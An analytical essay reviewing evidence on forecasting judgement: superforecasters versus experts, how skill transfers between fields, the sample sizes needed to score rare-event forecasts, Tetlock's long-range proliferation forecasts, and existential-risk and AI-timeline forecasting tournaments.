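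The forecasts that beat the analysts by about 30% came from a formula. It combined the latest forecasts of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, gave more weight to people with better records, and pushed the result toward 0 or 1. The researchers chose it after seeing how about twenty methods had done, and several others did nearly as well. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where people trade on what will happen, and it seems to have had few trades. The Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse. A representative of Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, has confirmed that nobody tested a pool made up only of superforecasters.

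The analysts may not have been specialists on the questions either. Intelligence analysts usually cover one region or subject, and a reader who commented on the review noted that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Much of the information is classified, so outsiders can't tell who answered which questions. The study may have compared two groups of generalists, one with a better formula.

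Technicalities and colleagues found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was unpublished, and the forecasters did better by about 3%. One study is weak evidence, but it suggests that practised generalists can roughly keep up with specialists on some questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the evidence "scant", but says that superforecasters did better than academics at estimating the ranges into which the effects of aid programmes would fall several years later.

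### Social scientists in the first year of the pandemic

Specialists should have their best chance of forecasting well on the subjects they study. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested them on such subjects. In 2020, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of past figures on American trends, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and bias against Asian Americans. They then forecast up to twelve of these trends for each of the next twelve months. The organisers also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public, and calculated what three simple methods would have predicted: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which treats future changes as random.

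On average the social scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did significantly better on four trends, such as life satisfaction, and no better on the other eight. They beat all three simple methods on only one trend. In a second round, 120 teams with six more months of data beat all three on five trends.

Knowing the topic helped, but not much. Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the trend, yet this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Experience of forecasting tournaments explained about 1%. How confident the teams felt had nothing to do with how accurate they were. (The pandemic and the protests after George Floyd's death made this an unusually hard year to forecast, so specialists might have done better in a calmer one.)

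These results agree fairly well with Tetlock's, although he found no gain from forecasting in one's own area. Expertise produces little accuracy about either social trends or world politics, so the advantage of specialists is hard to detect in these subjects, which are better suited to studying whatever gives foxes and superforecasters their advantage.

### Are the skills of judgement related?

Accuracy is one standard of good judgement, but it can be checked only once the outcome is known. In a 2017 paper, Mellers and colleagues asked whether superforecasters also do better on three standards that can be checked without an outcome: consistency (giving similar judgements to similar cases), discrimination (giving different judgements to different cases) and coherence (obeying the rules of logic and probability).

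They ran two online surveys six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186. Some forecasters took both.

To test consistency and discrimination, the researchers attached phrases like "doubtful" and "almost certain" to events such as a North Korean missile launch. Participants gave their best estimate of the probability each statement expressed, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. Superforecasters usually gave narrower ranges. In the first survey, their range for "almost impossible" averaged 17 percentage points, compared with 26 for regular forecasters and 30 for undergraduates. But the three groups were about equal on another measure of consistency, how much a phrase's meaning shifted from one event to another.

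Superforecasters also read "almost impossible" and "almost certain" as further apart in probability, which Mellers and colleagues counted as better discrimination. This is a strange measure. They admit there is little reason to think good judges *should* do this, and someone who takes "almost certain" to mean 98% isn't obviously a better judge than someone who takes it to mean 93%.

The coherence tests had right answers. In one, a patient had an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another, and people chose which of two tests would be more informative. Many preferred a less informative test that was more likely to confirm the probable disease. Superforecasters chose correctly 77% of the time, regular forecasters 63% and undergraduates 54%. Another task asked whether to order a test that couldn't change the treatment. Superforecasters correctly said no 71% of the time, regular forecasters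 63% and undergraduates 38%. A third task asked which intercepted message records would best show which of two enemies was about to attack. Superforecasters did slightly better there too, but the difference could be luck.

The second survey had five problems about updating a probability on new evidence. In one, 1% of women aged 40 who go for routine screening have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly gives a positive result to 9.6% of healthy women. The task was to find the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so the probability is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%.

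| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters correct | Regular forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer after a positive mammogram | 7.8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Crack in an engine part after a positive scan | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Which urn a black ball came from | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Which jar a plain cookie came from | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV after a positive test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

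An answer counted as correct if it was within one percentage point. Superforecasters did much better on every problem, but those who got a problem wrong were, with one exception, about as far off as other people who got it wrong. This suggests that more superforecasters knew the rule and used it, rather than that they had a better feel for probability, which should have made their wrong answers closer too. That fits the evidence from transfer research that explicit knowledge of probability can carry over.

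Superforecasters were best or tied for best on everything, but that doesn't show that a person who does well on one of the three standards tends to do well on the others. To test that, Mellers and colleagues calculated the correlations between the standards across everyone in each survey.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Coherence and discrimination | 0.13 | 0.25 |
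| Consistency and discrimination | 0.22 | 0.39 |

All six correlations are positive, and they average 0.20. In each survey the highest is between consistency and discrimination, which the researchers measured from the same answers. Someone who reads "almost certain" as 98% has hardly any room above that figure, so the range will tend to be narrow. Some of this highest correlation may therefore come from the scale rather than from skill.

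Mellers and colleagues then combined each person's results into one score. The correlation between this score and being a superforecaster was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. After they corrected for the unreliability of the scores, the correlations rose to 0.73 and 0.84, though the paper's discussion section gives the second as 0.82. They conclude that good judgement may be more unified than researchers had supposed.

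### How 0.3 can turn into 0.7

Both of the larger pairs of figures need careful reading, first because Mellers and colleagues compared extreme groups. Superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters, but they made up half of the first survey. Good forecasters who just missed the cut would have made the difference look less sharp, but they were much rarer in the survey than in the tournament.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose accuracy and the combined score have a correlation of 0.3 across all forecasters, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Superforecasters, as the top 2% in accuracy, average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so they will average about 2.4 × 0.3 = 0.7 standard deviations above the mean on the combined score. In a sample that is half superforecasters and half other forecasters, the correlation between the combined score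 and being a superforecaster would then be 0.35 or 0.44, depending on which of two standard formulas one uses. So the 0.46 in the first survey is about what one would expect if the correlation among forecasters in general were between 0.3 and 0.4.

The forecasters were also older than the undergraduates, at 37 on average compared with about 20, and all of them had degrees, while none of the undergraduates did. The regular forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability, while the superforecasters had worked in teams that discussed forecasts and reviewed mistakes. Some of the gap on the probability problems could easily come from practice.

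A different weakness of the correction for unreliability is that it assumes good judgement is a single ability. It divides a correlation by the square root of the score's reliability, which here means how well the parts of the score agree with one another. The published figures imply reliabilities of only about 0.40 and 0.51. The correction is right if the parts disagree because each is a noisy measure of one ability, but they would also disagree if they accurately measured several abilities. Because the correction treats all the disagreement as noise, the corrected figures can't be used as evidence for a single ability.

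Even if the correction is right, the corrected figure describes a perfect test, which nobody has. To know how well a person's coherence predicts their accuracy, we need the uncorrected figure for ordinary people, which is probably modest. Intelligence may also account for most of that relationship, although it can't fully explain it. In the tournaments, the correlation between accuracy and scores on a standard intelligence test was 0.23.

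These correlations also do not directly show whether good judgment carries over from one subject to another. The superforecasters could both forecast and solve probability puzzles, but nobody asked them to judge a dispute in medicine or archaeology.

### The general factor of correctness

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex (2015), put forward the boldest version of the idea. Psychologists speak of a general factor of intelligence because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Alexander asks whether there is also a "general factor of correctness", so that people who are right about one controversy tend to be right about unrelated ones. For example, some people believed early on that humans had reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, when most archaeologists disagreed, and that view is now probably the right one. If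 the factor exists, an economist who was among them deserves a little more trust about economics. (Alexander was responding to Yudkowsky's idea of a "correct contrarian cluster", which concerns people who are right when the experts are wrong.)

He sees several ways to be misled about this factor. People who always agree with the experts will be right about most things because they know whom to copy, so only disagreements with the experts should count. The factor might turn out to be intelligence or education under another name. It might exist only among the worst judges, if people who believe in Bigfoot are wrong about everything else while the rest of us vary at random. Or it might be only calibration, meaning skill with probabilities.

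Alexander tested the idea with a survey of readers of the website Less Wrong. Better-calibrated readers were more likely to believe in global warming (a correlation of 0.13) and to support immigration (0.06), even after he allowed for intelligence. The larger correlation explains less than 2% of the variation. He improvised the measure of calibration, as he acknowledges, and the readers of one website are an odd sample. Immigration is also partly a question of values, so it isn't clear that supporting it counts as being correct.

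His best evidence was the Good Judgment Project. He repeated the claim that its forecasters beat intelligence analysts, which now looks much weaker. But he also noticed that the forecasters had shown their skill only on international affairs, and he wanted to see the same people predict sports results, industry trends, the global temperature in 2030 and what the next space probe would find.

A team led by Mark Himmelstein has developed a one-hour test of forecasting ability. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of topics. That would be a correlation of about 0.87, far higher than intelligence tests achieve alone. Using data from the same project, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* that tests of reasoning and numeracy predicted accuracy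 in a second group of more than 1,000 people.

In the pilot study for that work, 170 people answered 15 questions each on economics, politics and popular entertainment. Every question asked for the future value of a figure that changes over time, and the researchers chose questions that laypeople could understand. So the results support a general skill at this one kind of task. Merkle and colleagues rate each person's ability with a single number because it is useful for prediction, but they call the assumption behind it "surely incorrect", since people have different strengths. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, says in its review of earlier work that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others.

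The truth is probably between Alexander's hypothesis and the view that skill never carries over to other fields. People who reason well, know some probability theory and are willing to change their minds will do somewhat better than others on most questions. How much better depends on the question, and the practical problem is to estimate from a thinker's good record on one subject how well they are likely to do on another.

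### How much of a good record should carry over

Suppose we know how well someone has done in field A and want to guess how good they are in field B. Let *z* be the person's record in A, measured in standard deviations above the average of some group, such as the entrants in a tournament. Let *r* be the reliability of the record, which is the share of the differences between people's records that comes from skill and not from luck. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between skill in A and skill in B across the group. If everything follows a normal distribution, then

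$$\text{expected skill in B} = \rho\sqrt{r}\,z$$

in standard deviations of skill in B.

The formula has two steps. First, a good record is partly luck, so we shrink it. On the scale of the records, the best guess of the skill behind a record of *z* is *rz*. Skill varies less than records do, with a standard deviation √*r* times as large, so the guess in standard deviations of skill is *rz*/√*r* = √*r* *z*. Second, skill in A is only partly shared with skill in B, so we multiply by ρ.

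Suppose a person's record is two standard deviations above average (*z* = 2), which puts them in the top 2 or 3% of the group, and *r* = 0.64. Their expected skill in A is then √0.64 × 2 = 1.6. Their expected skill in B is 0.48 (the 68th percentile) if ρ = 0.3, and 1.28 (the 90th percentile) if ρ = 0.8. These inputs don't come from a study, but they show how much the answer depends on ρ.

| Correlation of skill between fields (ρ) | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.64 | *r* = 0.9 |
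|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 50th | 50th |
| 0.3 | 62nd | 68th | 72nd |
| 0.5 | 69th | 79th | 83rd |
| 0.8 | 79th | 90th | 94th |
| 1 | 84th | 95th | 97th |

The table gives the expected percentile in B for someone with *z* = 2. Collecting more evidence about A raises *r*, which moves us to the right in the table, but this hardly helps when ρ is low. At ρ = 0.3, even a perfectly reliable record would put the person at only the 73rd percentile.

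These are averages, and individuals will vary around them. With *r* = 0.64, the person still has about a 31% chance of being below average in B if ρ = 0.3, and about a 5% chance if ρ = 0.8.

The percentile is also relative to the group in which we measured the record. If the group is amateur forecasters, the 68th percentile in B means better than 68% of amateur forecasters would be in B. That could be much worse than the worst specialist in a field like surgery, where specialists have a large advantage, but about as good as the average specialist on Tetlock's questions, where their advantage is small.

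We can learn *r* by checking whether the same people do well twice. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe a growing body of research in which accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. The Forecasting Collaborative's teams were less steady. A team's accuracy on a trend in the first round predicted its accuracy on the same trend in the second only weakly, with a typical standardised coefficient of 0.26. If we treat that as the reliability of a record with one entry, a standard formula says that a record about five times as long would be needed to reach 0.64:

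$$\frac{5 \times 0.26}{1 + 4 \times 0.26} \approx 0.64$$

There is much less evidence about ρ. The basketball experts' errors on matched basketball and marble problems had a correlation of 0.08, but that study measured coherence on one kind of problem, and its margin of error was wide. Mellers and colleagues found correlations of 0.08 to 0.39, but these were between standards of judgement, not between fields. The Good Judgment Project and the one-hour test suggest that ρ is well above zero among questions about current affairs and economic figures. None of these studies estimates ρ between forecasting and, say, medicine.

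Researchers could measure ρ without much difficulty by asking several hundred people to forecast, say, a hundred football results and the outcomes of a hundred drug trials. They would calculate the correlation between people's scores in the two fields, then divide it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the correlation was 0.3 and both reliabilities were 0.64, ρ would be 0.3/0.64, or about 0.47. The same kind of correction caused trouble above, but it would be safer here because the researchers could measure each field's reliability by comparing people's scores on two halves of its questions.

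ρ need not be the same for every pair of fields. It is probably high between French and Belgian elections, and may be near zero between elections and theology. It also depends on effort. Superforecasters attempted more questions than other people and updated their forecasts more often, which is part of why they did well. If someone like Bill Flack spends an evening researching a question about the Shanghai Free Trade Zone, his record is a good guide to his answer. If he gives an opinion about vitamin C over dinner without looking anything up, he has skipped much of what made him accurate, so a lower ρ applies.

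## Testing judgement when outcomes are slow or rare

Bill Flack could build a record of three hundred answers because most of the questions closed within months. Someone who forecasts wars, pandemics or the spread of nuclear weapons may wait decades for a result, and may see only a handful of such events in a lifetime. With so few results, the worse of two forecasters can easily have the better record.

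### How many questions it takes

Suppose that events of some kind happen with probability *p*. One forecaster always says *p*, and another always says *q*. On each question, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse than the first's by

$$D=(q-o)^2-(p-o)^2=(q-p)(q+p-2o)$$

where *o* is again the outcome, 1 or 0. Since *o* averages *p*, *D* averages (*q* − *p*)². But *D* jumps between two values that are 2|*q* − *p*| apart, so its standard deviation is 2|*q* − *p*|√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Over *N* independent questions, the standard error of the average gap (how far luck typically moves it) is that standard deviation divided by √*N*. If we want the expected gap to be two standard errors, we need

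$$(q-p)^2=\frac{4|q-p|\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{N}}\quad\text{and so}\quad N=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{(q-p)^2}$$

| True probability, which one forecaster gives | What the other forecaster says | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 84 |
| 10% | 20% | 144 |
| 45% | 55% | 396 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,584 |
| 2% | 1% | 3,136 |

Testing forecasts of rare events takes so many questions because few of the events happen. Among 1,584 events with a 1% chance, about 16 will occur, while a forecaster who says 2% expects about 32. Two standard errors is not a very strict standard, so even with that many questions, the better forecaster will have the worse score about once in 44 attempts.

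With fewer questions, the worse forecaster often looks better. Suppose events occur 45% of the time. Someone who always says 55% will look better than someone who always says 45% whenever more than half of the events happen. In a comment on *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a post about choosing between two oracles, a reader calculates that the chance of this is 24% after 51 questions and 8% after 201. Another reader asks whether it matters which forecaster is better if nobody can tell after 100 questions. It often doesn't when the choice is between 45% and 55%. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe might spend twice as much if the chance is 2% instead of 1%, and the answers to 100 questions would provide almost no evidence about which figure is right.

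The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If a single banking crisis would cause most of next year's recessions, asking whether each of fifty countries will have one is closer to asking one question than fifty. So hundreds of correct answers about one crisis may be no more evidence of a forecaster's skill than one correct answer.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Researchers can test long-range judgement by asking forecasters about many countries at once and then waiting decades for the outcomes. Tetlock did this on a small scale while collecting the forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988 and 1997 he asked a few groups about events up to 25 years away. The last of those periods ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

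The researchers looked for questions that were neither hopeless, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, nor trivial, such as whether Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. One set, used in both years, was about whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test. The other, used only in 1997, covered 40 possible secessions and border changes. For each question, people gave a probability for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

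Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them experts on nuclear proliferation. In 1997 there were 34, including 11 proliferation experts and nine experts on borders and secession. The others were well-educated generalists. Participants classified themselves, and in 1997 they were supposed to claim expertise only if they had written on the subject. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

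| Average Brier score | Experts on the subject | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The proliferation experts clearly did better than the others. Their calibration was nearly the same (an error of 0.002 against 0.003), but their discrimination was twice as good (0.046 against 0.023), so they mainly knew better which countries to worry about. They weren't simply alarmists, since events they gave a chance above 50% failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Over 10 and 25 years they also beat a formula that always gave the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known at the time of the forecasts.

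Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, and the generalists' tiny lead is well within the range of luck. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons specialists can draw on well-understood physics and engineering, but there is no equally solid science of secession. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea in 2006.

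This kind of knowledge may be fairly simple. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its survival is at stake, and whether allies could reassure it or outside pressure could stop it. A person can answer these by explicit reasoning, without having practised 25-year forecasts.

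The result should be treated with caution. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the experts' advantage depends largely on what they said about three countries. The statistical test that found the advantage compared scores on 126 items, but these overlap. For instance, North Korea's first nuclear test settled the 25-year question from 1988 and both the 10-year and 25-year questions from 1997. The items therefore provide much less evidence than 126 independent questions would.

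The probability scale was also coarse. It went up in steps of ten points, so people who thought a chance was closer to zero than to 10% had to put zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, and the study can't distinguish someone who thought a country had a 4% chance of building a bomb from someone who thought it had no chance. This hardly affects Brier scores, since a 4% forecast for something that happens scores 0.92 and a zero forecast scores 1. It matters much more for the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the event happens, the penalty is 3.2 for a 4% forecast, 4.6 for 1%, and infinite for zero. Tetlock and colleagues had to treat every zero as 1% to use this score.

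### If history had gone differently

Another reason for caution is that history happened only once, and Iran could easily have built a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power in 2008, and the experts' advantage on proliferation grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers, everyone's scores became much worse, but the experts still led by 0.36. Their advantage therefore doesn't depend on Iran not having built a bomb.

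The forecasters' success on nuclear war depends on luck, or at least nobody can show that it doesn't. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for the first 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| Average forecast for the first 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| Brier score, given that no war happened | 0.01 | 0.06 |
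| Brier score if war had come between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Brier score if war had come between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The experts were less worried about nuclear war than the others, so they did better when none happened and would have done worse if one had. Twenty-five years without one is weak evidence that they were right to be less worried. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of no war in 25 years would have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. At 1% a year it would have been 78%, and at 0.1% it would have been 98%. So 25 years without a war favours an estimate of 0.1% a year over one of 1% by odds of only about 5 to 4.

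Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for rare disasters because it heavily penalizes people who dismiss something that then happens. But no scoring rule can penalize anyone for dismissing a disaster that hasn't happened yet, so a person who underestimates a 1% risk will usually have an excellent record.

Trusting the experts completely would also make little difference here. They put the chance of nuclear use within 50 years at 29%, and the others put it at 30%. Over 100 years, the figures were 40% and 42%.

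One thing that an outsider can check without waiting is whether someone's short-range and long-range figures fit together. If the risk is the same in every period and the periods are independent, a 20% chance over five years implies 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who gave an event a chance of 10% or more over five years didn't increase it enough for the longer periods. The proliferation experts came closest to the right figures. (A forecaster may have good reasons to think a risk will fall over time, so a mismatch calls for a question and isn't proof of a mistake.)

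Sceptics of long-range forecasting can reply that the questions covered slow changes in a fairly calm period, which Tetlock and colleagues admit they chose to give forecasters a chance. They propose that sceptics and optimists agree on the next set of questions and bet on the result beforehand. For forecasts more than five years ahead, a sceptic might expect expertise to give an advantage of 0 standard deviations, give or take 0.1, while an optimist might expect 0.2, give or take 0.15. The advantage of 0.40 on proliferation exceeds the sceptic's expectation by four times the sceptic's margin, but exceeds the optimist's by only 1.3 times the optimist's margin. Without such bets, either side could explain away almost any result.

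### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test so far of judgement about distant dangers began in 2022, and most of its results are still years away. From June to October that year, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and pandemics to answer 172 forecasting questions. Some questions were about the next two years and others about 2100. Participants could win money for accuracy and for persuading one another.

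According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1% respectively. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and after four months of argument hardly anyone had changed their mind. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. An expert's knowledge of AI can't explain their view of pandemics, so part of the disagreement probably comes from a general outlook.

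The experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that people open to unusual ideas were more likely to stay. Another noted that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously.

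Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of the Institute's staff expected the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such numbers, but nobody had tested this in the tournament.

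The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the 172 questions that had been resolved by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Domain expertise and forecasting skill were therefore about equally useful on these questions.

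Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, nevertheless beat the typical individual forecaster. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow trends, which continued. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

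The experts and superforecasters made similar kinds of mistakes. They underestimated progress in AI, as the probabilities they had given to what actually happened show:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
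| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. If more of the questions had been about AI and fewer about climate, the experts would probably have looked like the better forecasters.

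The AI results favour the experts' forecasts less strongly than they appear to. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But AI progress was faster than expected in general, which improved all four scores at once. The evidence is therefore closer to that from a single surprise, which would favour their forecasts by about 3 to 1.

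### What a correlation of zero can show

The researchers hoped that short-run accuracy would help them decide whose long-run estimates to trust. So far it hasn't, because people's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each risk by 2100.

This means nobody can cite the tournament's best forecasters as a reason to believe that extinction is likely or unlikely. It also suggests that forecasting accuracy and views on extinction are not strongly linked, since a strong link would probably have shown up even in a rough measure.

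A modest link could still easily have gone undetected. Suppose that the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and that only a quarter of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions comes from skill. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is then 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 people, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so a link of this size would be indistinguishable from chance about half the time. Scores on unlikely events that didn't happen also do little to separate good forecasters from people who say "no" to everything.

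More importantly, the result can't show whether people who are accurate about next year are more accurate about 2100. Suppose the real chance of some catastrophe is 5%, the best short-run forecasters all give estimates between 3% and 7%, and the worst give anything from 0 to 10%. The correlation between short-run accuracy and the size of the estimate would be zero, even though the best short-run forecasters were also much better at judging the catastrophe. If this were happening, we would expect the most accurate people to agree with one another more closely than the rest do. But close agreement wouldn't prove that they were better at judging the catastrophe, because people also agree when they have read the same books.

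Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. This is plausible, but a reasonable person could make the same forecasts if they expected AI to be fairly harmless until it reached a certain level of ability and dangerous after that. The way to tell the two explanations apart is to see whether the person can name something that could happen before 2100 and would change their mind.

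A better test will be possible in 2030, when the next large group of questions settles. The researchers can then check directly whether short-run skill lasts by correlating people's accuracy about the first two or three years with their accuracy about the next five.

Even then, we will often learn little from a single question. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which is roughly AI as capable as people in all areas. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 0.99 to 0.91, which is nearly even.

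### A newer panel on AI

The 2025 scores may no longer be a good reason to assume that superforecasters underrate AI and to adjust their forecasts upwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a separate panel. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked its members when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

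Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, in 2047 rather than 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. AGI here meant AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The three-year difference is small next to the experts' own uncertainty, since they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 25% chance of it after 2065.

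The superforecasters and the experts had both raised their expectations since the summer of 2025, when they first rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. This about halved the gap, though the superforecasters still expected a slightly smaller impact. A forecasting record from 2022 reflects the information and habits people had then. If they have since learned from their mistakes, it is a poor guide to which way they will err next.

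Nobody knows yet whether the superforecasters have gone too far or not far enough, but early signs suggest that everyone was still too cautious. When the survey opened, AI could reliably manage software tasks of about an hour and a half, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

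### Signs that arrive early

Forecasts about a danger in 2100 can't be scored in time to help. Questions that settle next year are easy to score but may have little to do with that danger. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. One of its remedies, reciprocal scoring, doesn't require an outcome. Another is to find proxy questions that are closely connected with the distant outcome but not with one another, so that each adds new information.

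A conditional tree makes the connection explicit. Suppose Clara thinks that some catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening by 2100. She names a sign that could appear by 2030 and gives it a 30% chance. If the sign appears, she will raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 24%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 4%. Her figures are coherent because the two branches average out to her present estimate:

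$$0.3\times0.24+0.7\times0.04=0.072+0.028=0.10$$

If she had said that the sign would raise her estimate to 40%, that branch alone would contribute 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, more than the 10% she started with, and she would have to change one of the numbers. A tree can therefore reveal inconsistent estimates before any of the events happen.

Trees also help to sort out what two people disagree about. Suppose that Dan and Eve fill in the same tree:

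| | Chance of the sign | Catastrophe if the sign appears | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 30% | 24% | 4% | 10% |
| Dan | 5% | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| Eve | 30% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1% |

Clara and Dan agree about what the sign would mean but not about how likely it is, so their disagreement about the catastrophe will end in 2030. If the sign appears, both will put the chance of catastrophe at 24%, and the result will favour Clara's forecast by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, both will put the chance at 4%, and the result will favour Dan's by about 1.4 to 1. A single sign can't show who is the better forecaster.

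Clara and Eve agree about how likely the sign is but not about how likely the catastrophe is. They will get the same score in 2030 whether or not the sign appears. If it does appear, Clara's estimate of the probability of catastrophe will rise to 24% and Eve's to 2.4%, so they will be further apart in percentage points than before. We therefore can't use their accuracy about signs of this kind to decide which of them to believe about the catastrophe.

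Real disagreements can be closer to Clara and Eve's. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to spend eight weeks looking for signs that would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group ended with a median estimate of a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Of the signs that would be settled by 2030, the researchers expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap.

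Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100 (medians of 88% and 90%). They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Answers to questions about 2030 can do little to show which group is right.

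### Choosing a good sign

Many questions have no connection with the outcome at all. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that begins by asking whether the Boston Red Sox will win baseball's World Series. To find better ones, they propose an "evidence ratio", which compares how far a sign moves the average forecast with how much the forecasters disagree once they know the sign's result:

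$$\text{evidence ratio}=\frac{|\text{average forecast if the sign appears}-\text{average forecast if it doesn't}|}{\varepsilon+\text{average spread of forecasts within the two cases}}$$

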